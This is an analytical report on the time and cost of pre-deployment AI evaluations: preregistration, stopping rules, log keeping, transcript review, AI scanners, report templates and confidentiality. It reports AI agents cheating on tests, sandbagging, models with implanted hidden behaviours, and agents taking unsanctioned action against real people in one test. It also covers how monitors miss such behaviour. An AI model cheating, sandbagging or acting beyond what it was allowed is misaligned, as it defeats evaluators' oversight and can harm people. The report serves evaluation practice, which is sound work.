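The methods so far suit tests with known tasks and a known way of marking them. Alignment auditors who stick to a written list of suspicions will miss whatever is not on it, but a plan as broad as "look for misaligned behaviour" rules nothing out. Vaccaro acknowledges a version of this objection, that mandatory preregistration could discourage the unplanned exploration behind some of the field's most important findings.

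Testers sometimes can't write a detailed plan in advance because they don't yet know what they will find. Anthropic once had four teams audit a model that another group had trained to have a hidden flaw. The teams received the model and part of its training data but weren't told what the flaw was, so they began with an open-ended investigation. A detailed list of hypotheses written on the first morning would have been mostly guesswork. In their sabotage tests, Souly and colleagues had to remove an instruction that was making harmless tasks objectionable, a problem they could discover only by running the tests.

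Even so, an auditor can write down how they will search without knowing what they will find. The plan can list the tools and starting instructions, the number of runs or hours, what would count as a finding and when the search will stop. When an AI agent does the searching, much of this already exists in machine-readable form. In AuditBench, a collection of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, Anthropic used an auditing agent with a configurable set of tools to learn which ones worked best. Saving a dated copy of such an agent's configuration file records a good part of the plan.

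A stopping rule matters because an auditor who continues until something looks bad will usually find something. In a short window, the deadline often serves as the stopping rule, which is harmless because the date doesn't depend on what the auditor has seen. It is a problem when an auditor stops early after an alarming result, or drops a line of inquiry after a reassuring one, and then reports the rate as if they had planned the number of runs.

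Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, offer a partial solution. With ordinary statistics, an auditor who keeps checking for significance after every run will eventually get a false alarm about a sound model. They replace the usual test with a running bet, which lets the auditor choose each new case based on earlier results and stop at any time, while keeping the chance of a false alarm under a limit set at the start.

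Suppose the standard is that a model behaves acceptably at least 90% of the time in every common type of situation. The auditor suspects that in some type the true rate is only 70%, and starts with a stake of 1. Each bad run multiplies the stake by 3, which is 30% divided by 10%. Each good run multiplies it by 7/9, or 70% divided by 90%. If the model only just meets the standard, the auditor gains nothing on average:

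0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1

If a stake doesn't grow on average, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so an auditor who declares a failure at that point has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Three bad runs in a row would be enough, taking the stake to 27, as would four bad runs and five good ones, taking it to about 23.

The plan only has to state the standard, what counts as a bad run, how common a situation must be to matter, the suspected rate and the false-alarm limit. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations, which an auditor could check by hand in a short testing period.

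The method fits alignment audits imperfectly because it assumes that the auditor picks a type of situation and then draws cases from it at random. When an AI auditor invents scenarios to provoke the model, nobody knows how often anything similar would happen in real use. A clean result may show that this way of searching doesn't find failures, but Zhou and colleagues warn against concluding that a system is sound when the auditor was weak.

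A simpler approach is to explore freely, label that work as exploratory, and then check the most important finding on new runs. Suppose an auditor tries dozens of scenarios and finds one in which the model lies in 6 runs out of 10. The auditor picked that scenario because it looked bad, so 60% is likely to be too high. The auditor can write a paragraph that sets the prompt, the definition of a lie and the number of new runs (50), then do the runs overnight. If 15 of the 50 contain lies, the report can give 30% for that scenario and explain how the auditor found it. This might take an extra hour or two of staff time, mostly to check the answers.

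Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistration "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment", because anyone who doubts a result can run the experiment again. That argument is weak for pre-deployment audits. Outside readers can't rerun a test on a checkpoint that the developer never releases, so they depend on the auditor's records, including the deviation log, to learn which results came from exploration.

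### Planning one experiment at a time

Vaid's study of cheating agents is a good example of combining planning with discovery. It consists of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked in. Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the design, sample size, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code in a protocol saved in the project's repository. Vaid added any changes made during an experiment to the protocol, with a date and a reason.

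Because each protocol covered only one experiment, Vaid could follow up on surprises. Agents in teams cheated far more in their first round than agents working alone, even though they had not yet seen any cheating. In the next experiment, Vaid traced this to the sentence about accepted code. Later, a warning from an honest agent reduced cheating when it appeared in the team chat, but not when it appeared as a note in the team's shared record. Vaid then planned another experiment to compare the two directly. A single plan for all 17 experiments could not have included that comparison unless someone had guessed that the two warnings would have different effects.

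Each protocol also gave a range in which Vaid expected the result to fall. Evaluators could do the same with little effort by using the previous model's scores to predict the next one's. A result would then be "surprising", in UK AISI's term, if it fell outside the predicted range, and staff would have less room to argue about it afterwards.

In Vaid's first experiment, about a fifth of the submissions that the software flagged as cheating were not cheating. Vaid revised the software, and in the next six experiments at least 99% of the flags were right. In all seven experiments, AI models checked every flag without knowing which condition the submission came from, so the checking took little human time. Vaid decided to pool results across experiments only after running them, but discloses this and treats the tests planned for each experiment as the main evidence.

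*Safety Under Scaffolding* and *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, also from 2026, are further evidence that AI researchers can preregister their plans and record departures from them. But none of these studies had to be finished before a company released a model. Vaid worked with already public models whose weights did not change, and could fix the cheating detector before starting the second experiment. An evaluator who has eight days and finds that a fifth of the detector's flags are wrong must correct them within those eight days. With a template and runs that finish overnight, the evaluator could probably still manage two or three rounds of planned experiments, but not 17.

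## What does it cost to keep and read a full record of the tests?

An evaluator who starts a batch of runs in the evening may have several hundred new transcripts by morning. Testing software saves most of that material automatically, so keeping it takes little work, but reading all of it can take more staff hours than a short testing window allows.

### What goes into the record

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends in its 2026 guidance that evaluators record the model version, provider, code version and settings. It also recommends keeping the tested model's inputs and outputs, its interactions with the test environment (such as the commands it ran and what came back), and the logs of any AI grader. Each run should be tagged as debugging, tuning or the final test. Without the tags, a later reader can't tell an abandoned trial from an unwelcome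 result that someone left out.

The Inspect framework captures most of this record. It writes a log for every test, including those that crash or are interrupted, according to *Log Files*, a page of UK AISI's Inspect manual. Each log also includes the code version, according to UK AISI's *Log Viewer*.

| Part of the record | What Inspect saves | What staff add |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, outputs and environment | Messages, tool calls and their results | Any testing they did outside Inspect |
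| Grading | Scores and the grader's output | The reason for any corrected score |
| Model and provider | The model's name | Which checkpoint the developer supplied, and whether its safeguards were on |
| Code | The version used | What changed between versions, and why |
| Settings | The settings of each run | Why they dropped some settings and kept others |
| Purpose | Tags, if someone supplies them | The tags, and the reason for excluding a run |

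The notes in the last column are short. If two people make 30 such decisions between them during a testing window and spend two minutes on each note, the notes take one hour in total. They would struggle to write the notes later, because the log of a dropped prompt contains its score but not the reason for dropping it, which may have been a formatting bug or a result that staff disliked.

Inspect makes it easy to document score corrections. It keeps the old score next to the new one, with the name of the person who changed it and their reason, and recalculates the totals. The person only has to write a sentence such as "the grader misread the date format".

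The logs don't capture everything. By default, Inspect keeps the raw exchange with the model's provider only for the first few calls and for errors, although an evaluator can turn on full recording. When an expert questions a model by hand in a chat window, as in SecureBio's 22 hours of questioning, the conversations have to be saved separately. If a developer replaces a checkpoint without changing its name, the logs from before and after may look the same, so someone has to record the date of the change.

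### 3.2 gigabytes and 267 hours

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 tasks and runs each one 8 times. Each of the 1,600 transcripts contains 500,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

200 × 8 × 500,000 × 4 bytes = 3.2 gigabytes

That fits on any laptop. Files in Inspect's standard format are typically an eighth the size of plain text, which would reduce the total to about 0.4 gigabytes.

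The calculation assumes the software stores each message once. An AI agent usually receives the whole conversation again at every step, so a log that kept every request in full would grow with the square of the number of steps. With 100 steps of 5,000 tokens each, the same 1,600 runs would take about 160 gigabytes. Recent versions of Inspect remove the repeated messages and compress the rest better, and UK AISI reports that logs of typical agent tests have become about ten times smaller.

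Reading the record takes much more work than keeping it. At 10 minutes per transcript, 1,600 transcripts take about 267 hours to read, and two people have only 80 working hours in a five-day window. Reading a 5% sample of 80 transcripts takes about 13 hours, or a sixth of their time.

Ten minutes is also only enough to skim a transcript. A transcript of 500,000 tokens has roughly 375,000 words, which would take 25 hours to read at 250 words a minute, though much of it is code and computer output that a reader can skip. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide by staff of UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and others. It suggests reading some transcripts in full, only the start and end of others, and about five turns on either side of an interesting moment.

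They also recommend choosing transcripts that are likely to contain problems, such as very quick successes, runs that hit a limit, and cases where a model solved a hard task but failed an easy one. Choosing transcripts this way helps evaluators find faults but gives a poor estimate of how common those faults are. An evaluator who wants to report a rate also needs some randomly chosen transcripts and a record of which ones were chosen at random.

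A random sample can easily miss rare behaviour. If 16 of the 1,600 runs contain cheating, a 5% sample has about a 44% chance of missing all of them. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a hacking exercise by looking up the answer online, and one case in which o3 did. A 5% sample of GPT-5's runs would have had about an 86% chance of missing all three.

Cheating is often more common than that. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from UK AISI's cyber tests of 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, the lowest and highest being the first and last of these. At 12.6%, the sample of 80 would contain about ten cheating runs, enough to reveal the problem. About 190 more would be among the unread runs, and an evaluator would have to find those too to correct the score.

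Testers can save time by reading only the successful runs, since a cheat that fails doesn't raise the score. If the model passes 30% of its runs, that leaves 480 transcripts, which take 80 hours to read and still fill the whole two-person week. UK AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations to make sure cheating has not inflated the results.

### What reading the logs has revealed

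The case for spending this time is that reading transcripts has revealed errors that scores alone hid. In UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, staff examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times. Many transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words. One model refused the task in about 30% of its attempts. It typically typed its apology into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring software counted these refusals as failures, so the pass rate may have understated the model's hacking skill.

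Staff found this without reading every transcript. They read some failed runs from ten tasks and noticed the refusals. They then counted the messages in every transcript and saw that nearly a third of this model's runs were about 800 messages long. They confirmed the pattern by searching for the phrase "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Counting and searching take a computer very little time, even for thousands of transcripts, so any evaluator with saved logs can do both.

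Hidden errors can also come from the test itself. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline customers. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer broke the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had database or grading errors. When they removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models.

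That doubling is a little one-sided because the AI judges were told to look only at failed runs, so they could find correct answers marked wrong but not the reverse. Still, a fault in half the tasks is a serious problem for a published test, and underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it.

The logs also showed that simulated customers who pushed for an exception to the rules were about four times as likely to succeed with GPT-4 Turbo as with Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the two models scored about the same on the corrected test. A developer would want to know that before letting either model handle refunds.

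Kirgis and colleagues write that log analysis is "costly in time and money to conduct well", but they don't say how many hours they spent. They argue that it is cheaper than running more tests, in response to the objection that having a top model read million-token transcripts several times is expensive and that an evaluator on a fixed budget might learn more from extra runs. The arithmetic supports their claim for long tasks. In the example above, an agent that takes 100 steps processes about 25 million tokens, because it receives the conversation again at each step, while a judge reads the finished transcript of 500,000 tokens once. Discounts for repeated text and several rounds of judging would narrow the gap, but the judge would probably still be cheaper.

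Some events during a test need attention before anyone reads the record. On July 28, 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber test. The investigation, described in UK AISI's *Incident Report*, found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. Tests like these need live monitoring as well as a good archive.

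### Can AI do the reading?

Evaluators increasingly use scanners, programs that search transcripts for a particular behaviour. The simplest scanners search for keywords. Others give the transcript to an AI model with a rubric, a written rule for deciding whether the behaviour is present. CAISI recommends these tools because reading transcripts by hand can be "prohibitively time-consuming" and spot checks may miss infrequent cheating.

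Dubois and colleagues show that an AI scanner can do well on a clear question. They wanted to find runs in which a model had refused a hacking exercise, but a keyword search missed many refusals because the models worded them so differently. They then wrote a rubric with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and checked a scanner on 400 samples. It put 99.0% in the right category. When the question was only whether the model had refused at all, the scanner's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.998 out of 1.

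AI judges make more errors when the judgement is harder. Kirgis and colleagues compared two AI judges with their own manual review of the airline test, which found 25 faulty tasks. GPT-5 flagged 23 of these, but also 12 good tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24, but also 9 good tasks. Roughly a quarter to a third of the flags were therefore wrong, and an evaluator who removed every flagged task would have discarded those good tasks too.

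People disagree about such cases too. An Amazon team had checked the same 50 tasks by hand, and its verdicts matched those of Kirgis and colleagues on 41. Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts matched those of Kirgis and colleagues on 40. By this measure the judge is nearly as good as a second human team, but Kirgis and colleagues had seen an initial set of AI labels before their manual check, which may have influenced them. Dubois and colleagues recommend that human checkers not see the scanner's answers first.

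METR's *MALT* (2025) collects 10,919 transcripts of AI agents doing software and research tasks. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 of them by hand. On those, the best AI monitors caught 80% to 90% of the runs with cheating or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless runs.

These rates let us compare a scanner with random sampling. Suppose again that 16 of 1,600 runs contain cheating. The scanner catches 85% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,584, and people read every flagged run without making mistakes.

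| Approach | Transcripts that people read | Hours at 10 minutes each | Cheating runs found, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 1,600 | 267 | 16 |
| Read a random 5% | 80 | 13 | About 1 |
| Read what the scanner flags | About 93 | 15 | About 14 |

With two extra hours of work, the evaluator finds about 14 cheating runs instead of one. Of the 93 runs the scanner flags, 79 are false alarms, so publishing its count without checking it would make cheating look almost six times as common as it was. If 12.6% of the runs contained cheating, the scanner would flag about 240, and reading them would take 40 hours. That is half of the two-person week, but METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much can depend on which runs are labeled as cheating.

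A real audit could go worse than the table suggests. METR warns that many of its examples are obvious, because it had told the models to misbehave, and that some sandbagging may leave no trace in a transcript. Its monitors also needed to see the model's private reasoning to detect sandbagging well, though this made little difference for detecting cheating. The figures date from 2025. Newer models are probably better at scanning transcripts, but they may also cheat in ways that are harder to spot.

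Scanning itself costs money rather than staff time. UK AISI paid about £30 per scanner to check 90 long transcripts of failed hacking attempts, or roughly 33p per transcript. At that price, checking 1,600 transcripts would cost about £530 for one behaviour and about £5,300 for ten. UK AISI only spot-checked the scanners' answers and acknowledged that a statistical check would have been better.

### The human work behind a scanner

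Checking a scanner properly means labelling transcripts by hand and comparing those labels with the scanner's answers. Dubois and colleagues weren't sure how many to label and settled on 25% of their dataset. For a set of 1,600 transcripts, that would mean labelling 400. At 10 minutes each, this would take about 67 hours, or most of a working week for two people.

Much of this work doesn't have to be repeated for each test. An evaluator can label transcripts from public models months ahead and reuse the labels for each new version of the scanner. METR has already reviewed 2,690 transcripts, which would have taken about 450 hours at 10 minutes each, and has published a large part of the collection for others to use.

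Evaluators can also improve a scanner before the testing window opens. CAISI found that its AI reviewers were much more reliable when it gave them the intended solution to each task, and that clearer rules in the tested model's instructions reduced false alarms. It starts with reviewers that flag too much, then uses people's corrections to tighten the rubric. It also has several models review each transcript, so that one model's mistake matters less. The reviewers are asked to cite message numbers so that a person can go straight to the suspicious passage.

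Some of the checking has to be repeated with every release. Dubois and colleagues say that evaluators who change the model behind a scanner have to validate the scanner again. CAISI advises reviewing transcripts whenever a new model is tested, since the model may find new ways to cheat. Reading the flagged runs reveals false alarms, but not the cases the scanner missed. Reading 40 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts would take about seven hours. This would show whether the scanner misses a common behaviour, but would provide little evidence about a rare one.

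### Automated audits

Anthropic's Petri generates conversations and scores them. Its auditor model works from a seed, a short instruction written by people that describes the behaviour to look for, and a judge model scores the transcript. If Petri runs on Inspect, the logs include every conversation without extra work, even those in which nothing happened.

The staff time goes into writing the seeds and rubrics. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), each type of failure had its own seed and a scoring scale from 1 to 10. For jailbreaks, a clear refusal scored 1, meaningful partial help scored 5 to 7, and concrete, usable help with something harmful scored 8 to 10. The judge scored the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation, so a longer conversation gives the model more chances to earn a bad score. An evaluator comparing two models therefore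 has to use the same turn limit for both and record it.

A single audit is small enough for people to read a good share of it. *AuditBench* (2026) ran 106 seeds three times each, giving about 318 conversations per model of at most 15 turns each. It kept the 50 that the judge had scored as most concerning or bizarre and gave them to an AI investigator. A person could read those 50 in about eight hours, or the whole set in 53. But someone who read only the 50 couldn't tell how often the behaviour occurs, or what the judge missed among the other 268.

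More conversations don't always add much information. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used 1,500 conversations for each version of a model: 100 seeds for each of 15 types of failure. Scores for the same type of failure tended to be similar, so error bars that treated all 1,500 as independent were misleading. If the correlation between scores of the same type were only 0.05, statisticians would divide the sample size by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05, or about 6, leaving the equivalent of roughly 250 independent conversations. Anyone who wants to repeat that correction needs to know which seed each conversation came from, which is easy to save during the test.

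The record should also include the auditor's instructions. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an automated auditor elicits from a model can depend on the context the auditor receives. Two evaluators using the same seeds could therefore get different results from the same model if only one gave the auditor background documents.

Judges need to be checked separately on each rubric, because accuracy on one behaviour is poor evidence of accuracy on another. For example, the grader in UK AISI's sabotage tests produced far less reliable flags than Vaid's revised cheating detector. For an audit the size of the one in *AuditBench*, a reasonable check would be to read the 50 highest-scoring conversations and 30 random ones from the rest. This would take about 13 hours at 10 minutes per conversation, which is often enough time to read 15 turns properly.

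## How long does it take to check and write up the findings?

Checking and writing up a quick test can take longer than running it. UK AISI's 2024 target for its lightest automated tests was a few days, or one to two weeks with quality assurance and reporting. If "a few days" means three working days, the rest takes two days out of five (40%) to seven out of ten (70%). The institute gave only a single total, so a little of that time may be preparation.

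Quality assurance means making sure the results are sound before anyone relies on them. Staff read transcripts, rescore doubtful runs, recalculate figures and ask a colleague to read the draft.

UK AISI gave only the testing time for its more intensive tests, which was one to two weeks for tests with some manual work and several weeks for the most extensive. If a two-week test needed the same two to seven days of checking and writing, that work would take up 17% to 41% of the total time. The real share is probably higher, because expert probing produces conversations and judgements, which take longer to check than scores.

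The dates on finished reports are better evidence of actual practice than targets are, although they show elapsed time rather than hours of work. According to miclchen, METR stopped testing OpenAI's o1-preview on September 9, 2024. It published its report three days later, when the model came out. The gap was much longer for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. METR did most of the work in a week, but its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates the report April 4, at least five weeks after the release. The writing probably didn't take five weeks. After the release, the report could wait behind other work.

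### Two METR timelines

Two METR evaluations from 2025 have enough dates to show when the developer and the public each learned the results. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max dates come from METR's log, and the first two GPT-5 dates come from miclchen's compilation.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| METR receives its first checkpoint | July 10, 2025 | November 4, 2025 |
| METR shares preliminary findings | August 1 | November 14 |
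| METR publishes its report | August 7 | November 19 |
| Days from first access to preliminary findings | 22 | 10 |
| Days from preliminary findings to publication | 6 | 5 |

The final stage took 21% of the total time for GPT-5 and 33% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Both periods included a weekend, leaving four working days for GPT-5 and three for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting the day of publication. OpenAI also had to review METR's text, so METR could not spend all of that time on checking. But METR must have done some checking and writing before it shared anything, so the share of time spent on this work could be higher than these percentages.

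OpenAI had METR's preliminary findings five or six days before each release, while the public had to wait until release day. On August 7, OpenAI published METR's four main conclusions about GPT-5 and the time-horizon estimate in the model's system card. METR's full report, published the same day, added METR's reasoning, examples of cheating and checks on the estimate. Outside experts had no chance to question any of this before the model was released.

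A faster write-up would not have helped much with the risks METR was studying. METR noted in the system card that these risks also arise when a company uses a model internally or someone steals its weights (the files that make up the trained model). If METR had found a serious danger, the best time to act would have been before it received access. A few days matter more for dangers that begin with public access, such as a model helping strangers with biological weapons, because the company can still strengthen its safeguards or postpone the release.

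### What checking can change

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much a few hours of checking can change a result. An AI monitor searched 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27. Staff reviewed these by hand and decided that 14 were real cases of cheating. Counting those 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. At ten minutes per run, the review would have taken four and a half hours.

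A second check moved the estimate the other way. Staff had found seven broken or ambiguous tasks, and leaving them out raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. If METR had also counted the cheating runs as successes, the estimate would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, almost twice the published one.

Checking also removed some false alarms. The monitor flagged seven runs for signs of sandbagging, and staff rejected all seven. In tests of GPT-5's safeguards, nineteen biologists spent about 380 hours over ten days looking for jailbreaks and reported 46 possible ones. OpenAI judged that only three contained information of practical use for developing biological weapons, and that its monitoring system would have blocked those three. OpenAI was judging its own product, but reporting only the count of 46 would also have been misleading.

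A result needs more checking the closer it is to changing the conclusion. METR thought that even 5 hours 15 minutes was far from concerning, so it could publish with some questions still open. For example, it had not managed a like-for-like comparison of its own agent software with OpenAI's. But for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate changed drastically depending on how it counted cheating. An evaluator with two days left should therefore check whichever choice could reverse the main finding before reading another hundred transcripts at random.

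Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agree that evaluators should do some quality assurance even when resources are limited, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Readers can seldom tell whether evaluators did so. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025. Only four mentioned peer review or quality assurance before publication, and seven specified the evaluators' resources, such as time, computing power and level of access. One interviewee who writes such reports said time is hard to measure when the work is chaotic.

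### What evaluators still have to write by hand

A reporting template makes such omissions less likely, but someone has to fill it in. Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card" that covers the auditors, their methods, their access, their independence and any review of their work. They also want auditors to state their assumptions and limitations and justify their choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests and provides a three-page template. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead presents software that builds a record of each result from material that is already public.

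| Template | What staff can copy from plans and logs | What they must write by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | The scope, the methods, the dates of access | Assumptions, limitations, conflicts of interest, who reviewed the work |
| STREAM | Number of questions, model version, scores, number of runs | How staff elicited the model's abilities, what the results mean, any disagreements |
| Evaluation Cards | Nearly everything, which the software imports | A few optional details, such as whether a benchmark is still in use |

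The parts written by hand can be short. In Staufer and colleagues' scoring system, a report earned full marks for review if it stated that nobody had reviewed the work and explained why. But they accept that their template takes up time that auditors are already short of, especially in small organisations and urgent evaluations.

STREAM takes longer because staff repeat most of it for each test. Some of its criteria are alternatives, so about 18 apply to any one test, and another five apply once to the whole report. A report on six tests would therefore need about 113 answers:

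6 × 18 + 5 = 113

At five minutes per answer, that is about nine and a half hours. The next report should take less time. If the tests stay the same, so do the number of questions, the grading method and the human scores used for comparison. That leaves about six answers per test, on the model, the elicitation and the results, plus the five for the whole report. These 41 answers would take about three and a half hours. (The number of tests and the five minutes are illustrative.)

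Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to check and write up the findings. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, recommends that future studies measure both how much effort reporting takes and how well readers understand the result.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM reporting template to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 relevant criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, so developers could fill many of their gaps by copying one another. But even for its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met only 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. All three reports came out before STREAM, so these scores don't show how many developers have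 adopted it.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Some of these would take little time to meet. To provide a sample question, staff only have to choose an existing one and check that it is safe to publish. They can also write a full description of elicitation quickly if they kept notes as they worked. But no report stated concretely what results would have overturned its conclusions, and that statement belongs in the preregistered plan rather than in the final week's work.

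Stating which dated version of a model was tested would take only seconds. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 names the tested model as "gpt-5-thinking", while the company offers developers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that an outside auditor therefore can't tell which dated version produced the safety scores.

Other details take the judgement of someone who understands the test. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, which suggests that o3 was no better. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the report. Even so, a sentence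 warning that the easier version might have reached its ceiling would have helped readers.

### What public results leave out

Reuel and colleagues argue that new forms duplicate work developers already do for system cards, and that evaluators have seldom adopted such forms. To design their alternative, they reviewed 52 papers and conducted 10 or 12 interviews with technical and policy staff (the paper gives both numbers). They then combined results from leaderboards, testing software and community contributions with automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks. By June 2026, they had 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

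They grouped these results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and 96.5% of them lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For ordinary tests, the required settings were the temperature and the maximum length of the answer. Tests of agents also needed a plan and the limits on each run, and none of the agent results had either. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both a developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers supplied none of the basic settings for these pairs, and the outsiders supplied 16.6% on average.

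This is probably a publishing problem more than a testing problem. Software such as Inspect saves these settings automatically, so many evaluators must have them on file but leave them out of the published table. Including them would take one line. Without them, readers may struggle to explain why results disagree. For example, three organisations tested GPT-5 on the same set of mathematics problems, and their scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

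Reuel and colleagues also found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, or three fields out of 28. This low median mostly reflects missing descriptions in the system, and some of the benchmarks without one may have good documentation elsewhere. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an automatically generated description. Among the benchmarks used for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. No benchmark had a link to a preregistered plan, but some evaluators may have preregistered even though nobody had supplied a link to the system.

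The interviews contain little about how long it takes to produce a report. The head of policy at a non-profit described the time the software saves when reviewing results as "huge". But this is a reader's time, and the researchers had recruited interviewees through their own networks. No quoted interviewee said how many hours an evaluator spent on a report before or after adopting the software.

The study covers public benchmark results but not confidential audits, so it includes nothing like OpenAI's private answers to METR or SecureBio's hand-written conversations with GPT-5.5. Readers can't tell from the 96.5% figure whether an outside evaluator who published only a score kept a complete private file or almost nothing.

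### Finishing the file after release

Some of this work can wait until after the release, as it does in financial auditing in the United States. Auditors must finish their procedures and gather sufficient evidence before they release their report, but then have a fixed period to assemble the final file. In 2024, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of listed companies, voted to cut that period from 45 days to 14, starting with the largest firms. After the deadline, auditors may not delete anything from the file, but they may add documents if they record the date, the reason and who made the addition.

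An AI evaluator could adopt a similar rule. Before the findings are due, staff would finish the checks behind the main conclusions and write down why they excluded any runs. In the following two weeks, they would index the transcripts, fill in the rest of the template and write a methods section that an outsider can follow. If these later tasks took 20 hours, postponing them would free a quarter of the 80 hours that two people have in a five-day testing window.

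Some records can't wait until after publication, because people who already know the conclusion can tidy them to fit it. METR's staff, for example, had to decide which of 27 flagged runs were really cheating. Had they written their reasons two weeks after publication, they would have known that the 14 exclusions lowered the estimate by about an hour, and even an honest reviewer could then have remembered a borderline case as a clear one. The same applies to reasons for dropping a prompt, changing a scoring rule or stopping early.

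The objection is weaker for material that the software saved during testing, because putting 1,600 logs in order does not change their contents. To prove that nobody altered the logs later, the evaluator can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the files, on release day. Computing it takes minutes, and the evaluator can publish it while keeping the logs private.

A hash can't show whether someone deleted an unfavorable run before release day. To guard against that, the testing software could send each log straight to storage that the testers can't edit. Most of the work would be in the initial setup.

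A more ordinary risk is that nobody finishes the file. By the time a model is public, its evaluators may have three days to test the next one. PCAOB inspectors examine auditors' files, and the board can fine firms for breaking its rules. An AI evaluator that has told no one else it will complete a file can miss its deadline without anyone noticing. Stating the file's completion date in the published report would at least let readers see whether the evaluator met it.

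## What does secrecy add to the cost?

Evaluators who keep complete records can rarely publish all of them. Transcripts of a biology test may contain dangerous instructions, and a log of checkpoints shows how a company was changing an unannounced model. Staff therefore have to spend time controlling who reads the records as well as making them.

The developer wants to keep the unreleased model, its design and its training methods secret. The evaluator wants to protect its test questions, because a model that has trained on them can score well without having the ability they measure. Some information could also endanger the public if released, such as a working jailbreak or instructions for growing a pathogen. Most records contain more than one of these kinds of secret.

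| Record | Developer's secrets | Evaluator's secrets | Hazards to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan | That a new model is coming | Types of question, scoring rules | How an attack might work |
| Transcripts | What the model can do, its private reasoning | The questions themselves | Dangerous answers |
| Elicitation notes | Weak points in the safeguards | Methods that took months to develop | Working jailbreaks |
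| Deviation log | Dates and faults of checkpoints | Problems with the tests | Usually little |
| Draft findings | Internal incidents, unpublished scores | Usually little | Which model is easiest to misuse |

Even numerical data can reveal confidential information. Log-probabilities, which show how likely the model thinks each possible next token is, let an evaluator get a precise score from fewer runs. But *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that an attacker can use them to work out details of a model's architecture. Other leaks are easy to avoid. A developer that doesn't want to describe the version under test can give each version an arbitrary ID, which lets readers compare results and reveals nothing else.

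### Code names and closed groups

METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an evaluation know whose model they have, what it can do and when they are testing it. They give the model a code name such as "playful-panda" and call its developer "playful-panda lab". They use the code name even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it refers to. Only they can see the model's answers, and they work on a secret copy of METR's code.

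The policy also warns staff about small slips, such as a screen outside a meeting room displaying the name of a calendar event. Staff shouldn't confirm that METR has no access to a model, because their silence about the next model would then suggest that it does have access. New staff practise answering awkward questions in one-to-one training, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

UK AISI divides its staff into groups, each with a list of named members who see only what they need. It gives each main AI company and each pre-deployment test its own code name. It also runs regular penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break into its systems.

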